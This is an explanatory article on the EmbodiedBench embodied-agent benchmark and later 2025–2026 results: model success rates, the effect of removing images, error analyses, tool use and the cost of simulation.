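One EB-ALFRED instruction is to slice a tomato, heat it in the microwave and place it in the sink. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved it with 20 valid commands:

| Stage | High-level commands | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Get the knife | find knife, pick up | 2 |
| Slice the tomato | find tomato, slice | 2 |
| Put the knife away | find sink, put down | 2 |
| Fetch the tomato | find tomato, pick up | 2 |
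| Heat it | find microwave, open, put down, close, turn on, turn off, open, find tomato, pick up, close | 10 |
| Deliver it | find sink, put down | 2 |

Sonnet's first action was invalid. It then wrote all 20 commands in a single plan. Its description of the image mentions cabinets, a stove, two pots and a microwave, but no knife or tomato. Sonnet didn't need to see them, because "find" works for any object in the scene.

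With low-level moves, getting the knife is already a long task. Suppose it lies 2 m ahead and 1 m to the left, with nothing in the way. Using EB-Navigation's moves, the agent takes eight steps forward and four to the left. It then needs about three gripper actions to pick the knife up. In one of Yang and colleagues' worked examples, the arm picks up a star like this:

| Action | Position | Rotation | Gripper |
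|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the star | 50, 42, 17 | 6, 61, 36 | 1 (open) |
| Close the gripper | 50, 42, 17 | 6, 61, 36 | 0 (closed) |
| Lift | 47, 41, 26 | 6, 61, 36 | 0 (closed) |

The two high-level commands expand into about 15 low-level actions. At 12 moves each, the seven "find" commands in the full plan would take 84 moves for walking alone. No EmbodiedBench task requires an agent to carry out the full plan in low-level actions. EB-Navigation ends when the agent is near its target, and EB-Manipulation starts with the arm already at the table.

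The high-level version tests whether the model knows the steps and their order. For example, the model must put the knife down before it can pick up the tomato, and close the microwave before turning it on. The low-level environments test whether the model can recognise an object, judge its distance, avoid obstacles and line up a gripper.

### Scores with and without images

These are the success rates for some of the models tested in early 2025, all of them now old:

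| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 68.0% | 44.7% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3% | 56.3% | 24.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o, no images | 58.0% | 56.0% | 17.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0% | 32.7% | 32.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, no images | 31.3% | 36.7% | 8.3% | 6.6% |

Manipulation was the hardest environment for every model, but navigation was not always harder than household tasks. GPT-4o did about equally well on both.

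Removing the images made no clear difference to GPT-4o's household scores, which changed by +1.7 and −3.0 points, both less than the standard error of about 4 points. Its navigation score fell by 40 points, and on tasks where the target starts out of view it fell from 55% to 0%. Its manipulation score fell by 12.7 points, or 3.3 standard errors. GPT-4o mini's manipulation score was already so low with images that it could not fall much without them.

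Although they are set in 3D, EmbodiedBench's household tasks mainly test planning from text. The list of commands already names the objects, "find" locates them, and text feedback reports mistakes. Even in the subset that describes objects by their appearance, GPT-4o did slightly better without images, at 52% against 46% on EB-ALFRED and 74% against 68% on EB-Habitat. A model can often infer what a small red object with a green top is from the list of things it can pick up.

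Two smaller experiments support this. Without the ten worked examples, success on EB-ALFRED's basic tasks fell from 64% for GPT-4o and 72% for Sonnet to around 40% for both. Without the text feedback, success fell by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8 for Sonnet, but these smaller drops could be due to chance because there were only 50 tasks.

The visual aids seem to help with manipulation. Removing the numbered boxes lowered GPT-4o's score on the basic tasks from 39.6% to 27.1%, a difference of 6 tasks out of 48. Adding the two previous images also made results worse, which suggests that showing only the current picture in BALROG may not have lowered its models' scores much.

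Yang and colleagues call long tasks the hardest subset, which is true for some models. But on EB-Habitat, GPT-4o completed 64% of the long tasks and only 36% of the tasks that describe locations with phrases such as "the right receptacle of the left counter". This phrase could mean a drawer in the left counter or whatever stands to the right of that counter, so some of the low scores on this subset may reflect unclear instructions.

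### What went wrong

To find the most common errors, Yang and colleagues examined 110 of GPT-4o's failed episodes:

| Error | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 55% | 44% |
| Reasoning | 41% | 23% |
| Perception | 4% | 33% |

In EB-ALFRED, the most frequent planning errors were missing steps (23% of all errors) and invalid actions (22%). In another 13%, the model stopped because it wrongly judged the task complete. The 23% is the remainder after subtracting the other two shares. In manipulation, the planning errors were mostly inaccurate gripper positions, and the most common perception error was mistaking one object for another.

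EmbodiedBench's project page gives an example of each type of error. In a household task, the agent should have looked for a second book but kept handling the first. In a manipulation task, it misjudged an object's colour. In a navigation task, it recognised that a countertop was blocking it but did not try to go round.

GPT-4o and Sonnet earned almost the same partial credit on EB-ALFRED, meeting 65.1% and 65.3% of the goal conditions on average, although Sonnet completed more tasks. GPT-4o therefore met about a fifth of the conditions in its failed episodes, while Sonnet met only about 4%. Formatting may have contributed to this difference. Sonnet averaged 1.54 incorrectly formatted replies per episode, compared with 0.007 for GPT-4o, and the software can't carry out actions from a reply it can't read.

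### Scores in 2026

The newest full set of scores appears to be from May 2026, when Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, tested eight models on all four environments. They ran each model once as usual and once with access to more than 100 tools for jobs such as recognising objects and planning. The table gives the scores without and with tools:

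| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 81% → 92% | 67% → 77% | 62% → 85% | 37% → 38% |
| Claude 3.7 | 82% → 91% | 67% → 76% | 55% → 83% | 38% → 42% |
| GPT-5 | 62% → 81% | 57% → 75% | 57% → 85% | 27% → 35% |
| GPT-4o | 48% → 76% | 48% → 64% | 46% → 83% | 31% → 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20% → 72% | 23% → 39% | 42% → 80% | 19% → 27% |

Models were still weakest at manipulation. Without tools, Claude 4.6 did no better than the older Claude 3.7 on three of the environments, and its lead in navigation could be due to chance. Stronger models have come out since May, so these figures are a lower limit on what current models can do.

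These scores are also hard to compare with the 2025 scores. On the first three environments, GPT-4o scored 8 to 12 points lower here than in Yang and colleagues' test. *BrainMem* (2026) reports 67.7% for Claude 3.7 on EB-ALFRED, which is 14 points, or about four standard errors, below Zhou and colleagues' figure. The set-ups must differ somehow, so it is only safe to rank models using scores from the same study.

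The navigation scores with tools are a poor measure of the models' own ability. All eight models scored between 80% and 85% with tools, although they had ranged from 35% to 62% without them. An 8-billion-parameter model came within 5 points of Claude 4.6, so the tools were probably doing most of the navigating. On EB-Habitat's long tasks, each model scored exactly the same with and without tools, so the tools were probably not in use there.

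In a more recent ALFWorld test, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B a written guide to household tasks, which a model revised based on earlier episodes. With the guide, Qwen completed 93.28% of the games, which their paper, *EmbodiSkill*, describes as 31.58% better than GPT-5.2 without a guide. The figures fit 125 and 95 successes in 134 games, so the improvement is relative and GPT-5.2 scored about 71%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the maximum in Kumar and colleagues' ALFWorld test, so the best agents probably have little room left to improve on the text version.

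The closest evidence for the newest models comes from a different and harder test. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents control simulated robots, either directly or by writing programs. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 33.6% of 456 difficult tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25.0% and Gemini 4 Argon solved 24.1%. These scores aren't comparable with EmbodiedBench's because Wang and colleagues had removed tasks that they considered easy or that a smaller model had already solved.

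Those agents had only the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, a single attempt. An easier mode, available for 391 tasks, lets the agent read the simulator's full state and restart without limit. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on those tasks rose from 30% to 77% in the easier mode. The restarts helped it more than knowing exactly where the objects were, which suggests that imprecise perception was not its main problem.

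### What a 3D room adds

On a grid, an agent misses objects outside its view, but in a room it can also miss an object straight ahead that is hidden behind furniture or inside a closed cabinet. It can also lose sight of an object as it approaches. In one EB-Navigation episode, GPT-4o had to reach a pot on a counter to its front left. Its steps to the left were blocked several times, and it lost sight of the pot and had to turn to find it again. It succeeded after 17 of its 20 allowed moves.

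Positions are also continuous. BabyAI's "1 step forward" is always exactly one cell, while a gripper can miss by a centimetre. EB-Manipulation simplifies this by allowing 100 values for each of the three coordinates and 120 for each of the three angles. This still leaves

$$100^3 \times 120^3 \times 2 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{12}$$

possible actions at each step, compared with six in BabyAI-Text.

Objects also vary in appearance. All red balls in BabyAI look the same, but an EB-Navigation instruction can ask for a rectangular, yellowish object with a soft surface, and the model has to work out that this may be a pillow or a sponge. The tests without images show that this variety matters only if the action set makes the agent rely on images, and EB-ALFRED's "find" action removes most of that need.

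### What it costs

Simulating physics and drawing realistic rooms takes more computation than updating a grid. Wang and colleagues run some of their more demanding simulations at half real-time speed. At that speed, a million 10-second episodes on one machine would take about 230 days, whereas the 2018 BabyAI agent could learn from a million recorded episodes per level. Simulation speed matters most for training. When researchers only test a language model, the model itself is already slow. The four proprietary models in Zhou and colleagues' study averaged between 39 and 102 seconds per task without tools.

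A more complex simulator can also fail in more ways. Yang and colleagues found that in LoTa-Bench, "put down" could place an object on top of the sink instead of in it, so an agent could fail despite acting correctly. The software also couldn't handle two objects of the same type, and some of ALFRED's instructions said "potato" where the task involved a tomato. They corrected these faults for EB-ALFRED, but some tasks still look faulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *EmbodiedBench*, which republishes the results of 11 models on 969 of the tasks, lists an instruction to put a pan containing an apple in the fridge, which none of the models completed. Gemini 1.5 Pro planned to pick up the apple while holding the pan, which is impossible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a sensible plan to put the apple in the pan and then pick up the pan, so its failure could have come from a later mistake or from the simulator.

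The last drawback is that it is harder to tell why an agent failed. Ju and colleagues point out that an episode's outcome depends on perception, spatial understanding, the state of the objects and the reliability of each action, so a failed attempt does not prove that the agent's plan was wrong. Another instruction in the Stanford collection asks the agent to approach a flat, round item with a shiny golden surface. Of the six models whose answers the collection shows, three reported seeing such an item on the table and three did not. All six failed, so the success rate is 0% for both groups, although one had trouble seeing the item and the other had trouble reaching it.

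Wang and colleagues deal with this by splitting tasks into stages. If the task is to put a tomato in a closed fridge, for example, the agent passes the first stage by opening the door, the second by placing the tomato inside and the third by shutting the door. Another AI agent then reads the record of each failed attempt and marks the earliest mistake that the tested agent did not correct, or an irreversible event such as a fall. The researchers found that attempts at the same task tended to fail at the same stage, usually the first.
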